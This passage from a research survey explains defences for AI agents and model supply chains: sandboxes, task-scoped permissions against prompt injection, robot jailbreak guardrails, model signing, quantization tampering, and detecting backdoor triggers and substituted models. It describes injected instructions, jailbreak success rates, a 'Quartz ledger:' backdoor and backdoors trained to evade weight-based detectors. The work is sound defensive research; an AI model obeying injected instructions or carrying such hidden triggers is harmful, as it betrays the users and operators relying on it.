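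A sandbox can also fail because of bugs in the software that implements it. Tether's guarantees assume that the operating system, the recording of system calls and the proxy work correctly. The proofs cover the rules but not the part that interprets system calls, which has only been tested. When the developers set a language model to attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether did not account for some kinds of link between files. Two rounds of fixes reduced this to zero. That test used ten tasks in a simple artificial environment, so other gaps may remain.

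### Permissions for one task at a time

An assistant that can send emails, read documents and move money rarely needs all three for one request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the tool calls that its current task requires. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments. An ordinary program then checks every call against the list and blocks any that isn't on it.

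The list of permitted actions may have to change during a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to do what a certain email says. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read messages and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's account name, the list can shrink to allow posts only to that account.

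The language model proposes these changes, and an attacker could mislead it, for example with a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore passes each new list to a solver, a program that works out by logic whether the new list permits anything the old one didn't. A change that permits nothing new takes effect at once, and any other change needs a person's approval.

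Under Progent, an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The guarantee depends on who approves. Progent can refer requests for more permissions to a person, refuse them all or accept them all. If it accepts them all, a misled model can add any permission the attacker wants.

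### Asking a person

Human approval suits actions that the bank can't classify in advance, such as a first payment to a new recipient. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. Confirmation helps because the assistant may have confused two people with the same name.

A customer who must confirm every step gains little from an assistant and may stop reading the requests. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes to the list needed approval, so a person would have had fairly few to approve.

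If the assistant writes the approval question, it may be misled into describing a transfer to a fraudster as the electricity bill. The policy engine should write the question, using the account number and amount taken directly from the tool call. The user's approval should cover only that call, so that the assistant can't change the amount afterwards.

### What the rule languages can express

Two other systems use fixed permissions. Cedar, from Amazon, is a language for writing rules about who may perform which action on which resource. OpenShell, from NVIDIA, checks an agent's actions against lists of what the agent may use. According to *Tether*, neither keeps a record of earlier steps.

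| System | What a rule refers to | Memory of earlier steps | Can it enforce the daily cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event and conditions that the host programs | Whatever the conditions look up | Yes, if a condition reads the day's total |
| Progent | Tools and their arguments | The list of permissions can change after each step | Only if the language model lowers the limit after every transfer |
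| Cedar | A user, an action and a resource, with conditions | None | Yes, if the bank supplies the total with each request |
| OpenShell | Lists of permitted resources | None | No |
| Tether | File, network and privilege actions, and data labels | Labels on files and on the agent | No, because its rules can't add amounts |

With Progent, a language model could reduce the permitted amount to 400 after a transfer of 600, and the solver would accept this as a restriction. But nothing forces the model to propose the reduction. Progent guarantees only that permissions don't grow without approval.

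Tether has the most elaborate memory of the five systems but can't enforce the bank's simplest rule. Cedar can enforce it without any memory, provided the bank's software keeps the total and sends it to Cedar. The bank might well use both kinds of system, one for payments and one for data.

### Rules that depend on the surroundings

Some rules are too general for a program to check directly. "Do not harm anyone" means something different for a robot in an empty corridor than for one beside a crowded emergency exit.

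*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which keeps a robot's actions within set rules in two stages. First, a language model turns the general rules into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings, such as never entering a particular area. The model receives the rules and a map of the surroundings but not the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it. Then an ordinary program checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them.

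Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. They used ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per type of attack. Jailbreaks made for the unguarded robot led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could adapt to RoboGuard, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.2%, depending on how much of its inner workings they could observe. On a real robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and failed with it. The robot still completed every safe task, though only ten kinds were tested.

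The second stage provably enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the failures came from the first stage. In some trials, for example, the language model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning helped considerably. Without it, the attack success rate in one test rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map also has to be accurate, since the model can't write a constraint about a person who isn't on it.

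An approved action can become unsafe while a robot is carrying it out, for example when someone steps into its path. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, added a monitor that keeps checking after approval and can interrupt the robot or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, their system stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions before they started. When conditions changed during an action, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the system and 100% without it.

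### Safe steps and safe results

A policy engine can block every forbidden step and still leave the customer worse off. Suppose a customer's rent rises from 950 to 1,100 dollars, and she asks the assistant to replace her standing order. The assistant cancels the old order, which the rules allow, and then proposes a new one for 1,100 dollars. The engine blocks the new order because it exceeds the payment cap, so no rule is broken but the rent goes unpaid.

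Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of how to specify and enforce rules for agents, recommend measuring the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. This rate can be low even when most unsafe actions are blocked, although the evidence comes from a single study, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left under 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but the review notes that such guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

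Reddy and colleagues' airline tests are more encouraging, but they also show the limits of gates. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final booking was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The four gates checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

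They ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something at least once, where GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance. This difference is good evidence that the gates caused the improvement. But about two thirds of the gated runs in those 26 tasks still failed, because an agent whose wrong action is blocked still has to find the right one.

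For the rent, the bank could give the assistant a single tool that replaces a standing order. The policy engine would check the new amount before the tool cancelled the old order. If the engine rejected that amount, the old order would stay in place.

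## How can a user tell that a model file is the one its developer released?

A policy engine can cap payments no matter which model proposes them, but the bank chose and tested one particular model for its assistant. That model's file may pass through a model hub and a stranger's conversion program before the bank downloads it. To check whether anyone changed the file on the way, the bank needs a reference that only the developer could have produced.

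### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do.

If the developer only posts the hash next to the file, someone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this because producing a valid one requires a private key that the developer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the developer publishes.

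In RSA, one of the standard methods, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. To sign a hash *h*, the developer computes

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The user computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives back *h* if the signature is genuine. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 4 gets the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. To check it, the user cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. In practice *n* has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *n* and *e* at that size.

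### Signing a whole model

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing them together, which Google, NVIDIA and other companies developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works as follows:

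1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files stay as they are.
4. If the developer uses Sigstore, a public signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

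If each file has its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over a list of all the files' hashes prevents this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a list lets users check only the files they need. Programs can also hash several files, or several parts of a very large file, at the same time.

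### Short-lived keys and a public log

If a developer keeps one private key for years, someone may steal it and sign malicious models with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid this. The developer's training program logs in under the developer's identity, such as a company account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log.

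The log lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired. It also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed, if the company monitors the log for signatures it did not authorize.

Users can confirm that the log contains a signature without downloading the whole log. The log's software builds a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the software supplies one neighbouring hash per level, and the user recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

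The user also has to know whose signature to expect, because a stranger can sign a tampered model under their own name and the signature will be valid. IBM's command for verifying its Granite models therefore specifies the IBM address that must have signed them.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Google helped write the signing software and wants model hubs to build it in. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that signed models automatically when people uploaded them. A signature made at upload shows who uploaded the model, but not that the uploaded file matches the trained model.

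Hugging Face lets people sign the changes they make to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, a 2024 comparison, found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

NVIDIA puts a "Signed" badge on a model's page, but to check the files, a user has to install a program, download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. IBM's users also run the check by hand. It is unclear how many users run these checks, and a signature doesn't protect those who don't.

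CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature right after download and again just before loading, since someone could alter the copy on the bank's disk in between.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signer's key or account approved this exact list of files, and that the files haven't changed since. CoSAI points out that it doesn't show that the model is accurate, fair or robust. Google's claim that users can trust a signed model assumes that nobody compromised the systems that trained it. The signature on an old release with a known fault also stays valid after the developer replaces that release.

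A signature can still be useful inside one company. The bank's validation team could sign each version of the credit-scoring model that it approves, and the bank could configure its servers to load only the signed versions. An employee would then need the team's key to put an untested version into service.

### Compressed copies

Many users run a quantized copy, which the developer's signature does not cover. Hugging Face (2026) observes that individuals and small groups who quantize and redistribute models now influence much of what typical users can run.

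A signature from the person who quantized a model shows only who made the quantized file. As Liu and Tsai explain, a dishonest quantizer can insert a backdoor and still sign the file validly. To confirm that the file came from the developer's model, someone has to repeat the conversion from the developer's signed weights and get a file with the same hash.

Liu and Tsai could do this for most of their test files only after supplying two settings missing from the model pages. One was how the conversion program rounds. Some builds round after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, while others round only at the end. A computer that keeps three digits would calculate 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 as 0 if it first rounds the product, 1.5129, to 1.51, and as 0.0029 if it rounds only at the end. Differences like this can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and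 therefore the codes it stores.

The other missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests about 4 bits per weight, but publishers often store some parts more precisely, and the model page doesn't list which. One publisher offered a small Qwen model in 23 formats. Liu and Tsai couldn't rebuild any of the 23 from the label alone, but they could rebuild all of them after copying the precision settings from the finished files.

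With both settings, Liu and Tsai rebuilt 7 of 8 files on x86 processors, the kind in most servers. On Arm processors, they rebuilt 5 of 8, though two of the failed rebuilds differed from the published files only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the conversion program, whose output also depends on the publisher's processor. They tried six configurations, and none reproduced the file.

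Part of this problem is easy to fix. One compiler setting made the program llama.cpp produce identical files on both kinds of processor in all four formats tested, with no measurable effect on quality in the one model checked. The setting was still not the default as of September 2026.

The importance matrix, a file of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text, is harder to deal with. The conversion program uses it to determine which weights need the most accuracy. Liu and Tsai recomputed a matrix from the same text and weights, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself and include its hash in the record.

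### Why a near match is not enough

A bank that can't rebuild a file exactly might accept one that comes close. Liu and Tsai tested this by comparing untampered rebuilds from different machines with files they had tampered with. Differences between the untampered rebuilds were mostly tiny, while changing a stored code by one step usually moved the weight much further. But a threshold loose enough to accept all the untampered rebuilds would also let an attacker make about two million such changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without detection.

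A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made small edits, each below the threshold, to the numbers that represent one word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If a file has *N* blocks and an attacker has altered *m* of them, checking *k* blocks finds at least one with a probability of at least

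1 − e^(−*km*/*N*).

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the bank needs to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is altered, it needs to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest of everything they used, including the original weights, the settings and the importance matrix. Independent volunteers would then repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. Up to 148 of the 198 repositories Liu and Tsai examined already have public source weights and any importance matrix they need, so most of them lack only a record of how the publisher ran the conversion.

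The bank can also avoid the middleman by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself. Liu and Tsai did their conversions on an Apple computer and a workstation. Neither this nor the previous approach helps against Egashira and colleagues' attack, because a faithful conversion of their malicious original reproduces the harmful file exactly.

### The files around the weights

A model's folder also holds the tokenizer, the chat template and sometimes program code. The OMS manifest covers these files only if the developer includes them. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program, and people then add or edit templates and other small files. An attacker can do the same without invalidating the signature. Signing the entire release and checking the signature at the time of use would completely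 block the paper's attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people expect to adjust templates.

A checker also has to look for unlisted files. If someone adds a malicious script to the folder, every listed file still matches its hash. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject models with extra files like this. Some exceptions are hard to avoid. For example, IBM's command skips two items created by Git, a version-control program. But the signature does not protect anything that the check skips.

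Google warns that an attacker can hide code in a saved model file. Many scoring models written in Python use a format called pickle, which can run commands as the file loads, so a check after loading comes too late. Even a genuine signature on a pickle file doesn't show that the code inside is harmless. One rule that a company might add to its signature check, according to CoSAI, is a ban on pickle files.

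The verification program is one more download that someone could fake. NVIDIA advises users to check its hash before they install it.

### Genuine files with hidden behaviour

An attacker who corrupts a model's training doesn't need to touch the file afterwards. The attacker usually adds poisoned examples that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small models that answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", one of these models agrees with the user's suggestion. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this backdoor, as it missed the trigger word in Su and colleagues' experiment.

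One way to look for a trigger is to run the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes results for Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized fragments of its training examples, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention (which determines how much each token influences the others). It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

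Those models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and each backdoor produced a fixed output. The test included only 13 clean models, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean thousands of clean models wrongly flagged on Hugging Face, which held more than 590,000 models in early 2024.

The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the memorized text, so it works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

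### Reading the weights

Khilar's own method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score *x* to

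*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. Five are enough. For the model above, the highest *z* among 49,152 tokens belonged to "ledger".

The method ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two kinds of small model. In a separate detection test, it at first flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar corrected for differences in how much fine-tuning had changed each model overall. But an attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep the score low. Khilar tried this on eight models, and the method missed the trigger in all of them. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

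It's also unclear whether the method would work on a model large enough for the bank's assistant. Khilar used an artificial task and tested no model much larger than half a billion weights. Other work that Khilar reviews suggests that size is a problem. One method for recognizing poisoned adapters from their weights ranked them above clean ones every time at 1.5 billion weights, but only 65% of the time at 7 billion (guessing would give 50%).

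According to Khilar, a US government research programme similarly found that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean reference models are available, and much less well on large, complex ones. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes an experiment on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors.

Khilar cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, and by others, that someone who sets the weights of certain networks directly can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will detect. The proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison the training data, and poisoning may leave more evidence.

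### Watching for the trigger in use

If the bank can't find a trigger in advance, it may still detect one when somebody uses it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find the main directions in which the weights changed, then monitors the model's activations along them. On one group of fully fine-tuned models, it flagged every prompt that contained the trigger, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Khilar reports that across all its tests, it caught from 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the test. The bank would again need the original base model.

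Activation probes have also done well on models in which researchers had planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored cases where the model was about to misbehave above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, even though the probes had not been trained on the trigger. It cautions that they may fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

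*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. It separated prompts containing triggers from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But the study used triggers of its own choosing, so it could compare prompts with and without them. A bank checking an unfamiliar file can't make that comparison because it has no examples of triggered prompts.

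### Keeping a record of the ingredients

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. If researchers discover that a dataset was poisoned, a user can search these lists for every model trained on it, though the lists can't reveal a backdoor themselves. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for such lists, describe a model's history without proving it, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. A supplier could leave out an embarrassing dataset, and signing the list would only show who wrote it.

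Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements. The first covers the training data, the next covers the weights and contains a hash of the first, and another covers any quantized copy. Later statements would cover the running model and would also need evidence from the hardware. Sharif submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October, but Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

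For a quantized copy, the March version records hashes of the original weights, the copy and the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding errors in every layer. A user could reject a copy with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai object that such a check misses changes like their edit to the word "hot". The draft also doesn't require the importance matrix or enough detail about the conversion program for someone else to build an equivalent one, so the bank still couldn't count on reproducing the file.

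For training data, the developer would hash every document and sign the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, proving that one of them was in the training set takes 24 hashes. This would help an investigator who already suspects a particular document, but it would be less useful to a user who wants to know whether the model is safe, because a poisoned document gets a hash like any other. The draft cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. That would be less than 0.002% of the 15 million documents in the example.

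## How can a host prove which model it is running?

If the bank's assistant runs on another company's servers, the bank can't hash the model file itself. The host could show an inspector a correctly signed model and then serve customers a 4-bit copy. To prove which model it is running, the host can have its hardware sign a statement of which model is loaded, let someone rerun part of the computation, or attach a mathematical proof to its answers.

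### A signed statement from the processor

Attestation relies on a private key that the chipmaker builds into a processor and that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it. It combines the hashes into one running value, *M* ← hash(*M*, next component), so a change to any component changes the final *M*. This value is called the measurement.
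2. The bank sends a random number, which prevents the host from replaying an old statement.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a new public encryption key. The matching private key never leaves the protected part of the machine.
4. The bank's program checks the signature using the chipmaker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. If both are correct, the program encrypts the customer's request with the new key and sends it.

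The measurement doesn't automatically cover the weights. The approved software has to hash them as it loads them, then either add the hash to the signed statement or refuse any file with the wrong hash. Otherwise, the bank learns which program is running but not which model.

Confidential computing combines attestation with a protected area of memory, or enclave, that the server's own administrators can't read. NVIDIA brought it to GPUs, the most common accelerators, with its H100 chip. The bank then has to check statements from both the processor and the GPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange, which takes time. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured overhead of about 20% on the H100. It adds that only certain NVIDIA chips support confidential computing, so hosts with other accelerators would need a costly redesign.

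Apple has offered a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log, and the customer's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurement appears there. Phala Network rents out protected machines with GPUs, on which customers can run ordinary packaged programs, according to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

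Attestation is weakest against someone who can open the server. Researchers have shown that a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory can defeat the protection, and in some cases they recovered signing keys, which would let a host forge statements. Others have caused memory faults that change stored values. Chipmakers have responded with firmware that checks the memory at start-up and with advice to turn on error correction, but they generally don't promise that their products will prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the memory. The host, which is the party under suspicion, usually has that access.

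Like a hash check, attestation can't show that the approved software works properly, so it would have missed the bugs that made Anthropic's servers choose wrong tokens in 2025.

### Why honest reruns differ

A verifier who has the weights can instead repeat some of the host's work and compare the results. This comparison is difficult because two runs of the same model on the same text often give slightly different numbers, even when the host is honest.

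Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts in parallel. How it splits them depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The bank's answer can therefore change because other customers are using the server at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model.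 The software always picked the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

### Making reruns match exactly

These differences look random, but most of them have causes that a host can record. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran models on NVIDIA GPUs with standard software and got identical results to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same. This held even across different cards of the same type. The verifier needs to know:

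- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantized form the host uses
- how the host divides the model among its GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Cankaya found true randomness only in some programs for quantized models. These programs add partial sums in whatever order the sums finish.

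The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU as the host. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of NVIDIA GPU round numbers. In one test on part of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the largest current models are of this type.

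Exact matching can reveal when a host secretly adds work to a batch, because the extra work usually changes the rounding errors in the results. But Cankaya found that for prompts above about 4,000 tokens, the results from processing the prompt no longer depended on the batch size, so they wouldn't reveal the extra work.

Another approach is to make the results independent of the batch size. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published GPU programs that do this, but they slow the server down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of speed at about 61.5% for the original version and 34% for a later one, while Cankaya gives about 20% for the original. DeepSeek claims very little loss for its own version.

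Factors other than batch size can also change the results. *Vosti* (2026) tested the modes meant to make results repeatable in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. Both still produced mismatches when the server split a prompt into different-sized pieces or reused earlier work, among other changes. Vosti's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens in the usual way, then recomputes them in a fixed arrangement before releasing them to the user. If a token differs, the server goes back and corrects it. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition, and reports identical results on a CPU and a GPU.

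A bank may not want a verifier to read its customers' messages. *EigenAI* (2026) reruns the inference inside an enclave, which decrypts the request, compares the outputs bit for bit and then erases the keys. This protects the messages but again requires trusting the chipmaker.

### Comparing activations

When exact matching is impractical, the verifier can accept small differences and look for large ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with activations from the model's last layer.

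They compare only the largest activations because these are the most stable. Small values often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. In 2,000 reruns of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the exponent (explained below) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all activations.

In TOPLOC, the host saves the 128 largest last-layer activations and their positions once every 32 tokens. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. Another 2 bytes hold a number needed to decode them, for a total of 258 bytes. Storing the activations and positions directly would take 768 bytes, with 2 bytes for each activation and 4 for its position. Saving every last-layer activation for the same 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes.

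The verifier then runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares its own values with the saved ones. Computers store each value as a fraction and an exponent. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and the format used here stores the 0.625 as 80, because it equals 80/128. If the verifier gets 6.53125, the exponent is still 2 but the stored fraction is 81, a difference of 1. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the differences between fractions have a mean above 10 or a median above 8.

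Ong and colleagues used fixed thresholds to detect every change of model, prompt or precision that they tested, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues report that these thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantization. They got much better results from the same data by training a classifier for each model.

TOPLOC also can't show how the host chose its tokens. A host could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the correct model and record the resulting activations, which would match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the host nothing, because it has to run the correct model anyway. But the correct model can process a finished text faster than it can write one token at a time, so the host might still save some money.

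### Fixing the random seed

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens. It needs no saved activations because it uses the answer itself as evidence.

Many programs that run language models choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores:

score of token *i* = ℓ*ᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*,

where ℓ*ᵢ* is the model's own score for the token, *gᵢ* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. The token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can recreate exactly the same noise.

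Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.20 for "yes", 5.18 for "no" and 2.10 for "maybe". An honest host would normally answer "yes". Rounding could explain a "no", which is 0.02 lower, but almost certainly not a "maybe", which is 3.10 lower. At each position, the verifier uses the host's own earlier tokens, so one harmless difference doesn't affect every later comparison. It then caps extreme gaps, averages them all, and compares the result with those from known honest runs.

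More than 98% of tokens match exactly between honest runs. Many also match when the host has quantized the model, so the verifier needs a fairly long text. For 4-bit quantization, 300 tokens gave an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the probability that a text from the quantized model looks more suspicious than one from an honest host. That figure covers all thresholds. When the false-positive rate was held below 1%, a corresponding measure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens on the hardest model tested.

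Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. On the same model, the method needed several thousand tokens to detect that the host had stored its record of earlier tokens at 8-bit precision. Even after 10,000 tokens, it didn't detect that the host was using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, unless the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the host.

Without the seed, a verifier can check only whether the tokens are about as probable as they should be, and a dishonest host can evade that check. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as probable as expected. The check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

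The host has to disclose how its software picks tokens and let customers set the seed. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can run the test without the host's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that served the same Llama model. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by using the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

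If the host saves activations, a variant called Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that the host and verifier share, and it needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

### How many answers to check

Nobody has to rerun every answer. Suppose a host serves 1% of its answers from another model, and an audit always detects a substitution. The probability that one random audit finds nothing is 0.99. For 300 audits it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier finds at least one substitution with a probability of about 95%. If the host cheats on a share *p* of answers and each audit detects cheating with probability *d*, the chance of at least one detection in *k* audits is

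1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*.

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 audits are as informative for a billion answers as for 100,000. But the chance of catching a host does depend on which answers the verifier samples from. If the bank accounts for 0.01% of a host's traffic and the host cheats only the bank, a single audit of the bank's answers would be enough to find it, while 300 audits spread over all customers would have a 3% chance.

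The host must also hand over its records before it learns which answers the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this process for a model trained with the help of strangers' computers. The strangers submitted generated text with TOPLOC records, and the project paid for valid work and penalized invalid work. Since they didn't know which texts the project would check, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

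A verifier can process a finished answer in one parallel pass instead of writing it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* reports checks up to 100 times as fast as the original generation, while Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at 3 to 5 times. Wang and colleagues claim an overhead of about 1% for VeriLLM, a system in which strangers check each other's work. But they calculate this by dividing the prompt's length by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. Cankaya cites averages of about 5,400 tokens for prompts and 600 for answers on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. At those lengths, the formula gives 90%.

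Strangers acting as verifiers may approve everything to save themselves the work. VeriLLM makes each verifier submit a hash of its own activations, then reveal a few randomly chosen values. A verifier whose values are wrong loses a deposit.

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also have to reproduce a GPU's rounding. Checking that many answers gives a 96% chance of catching a host that cheats on 0.1% of them.

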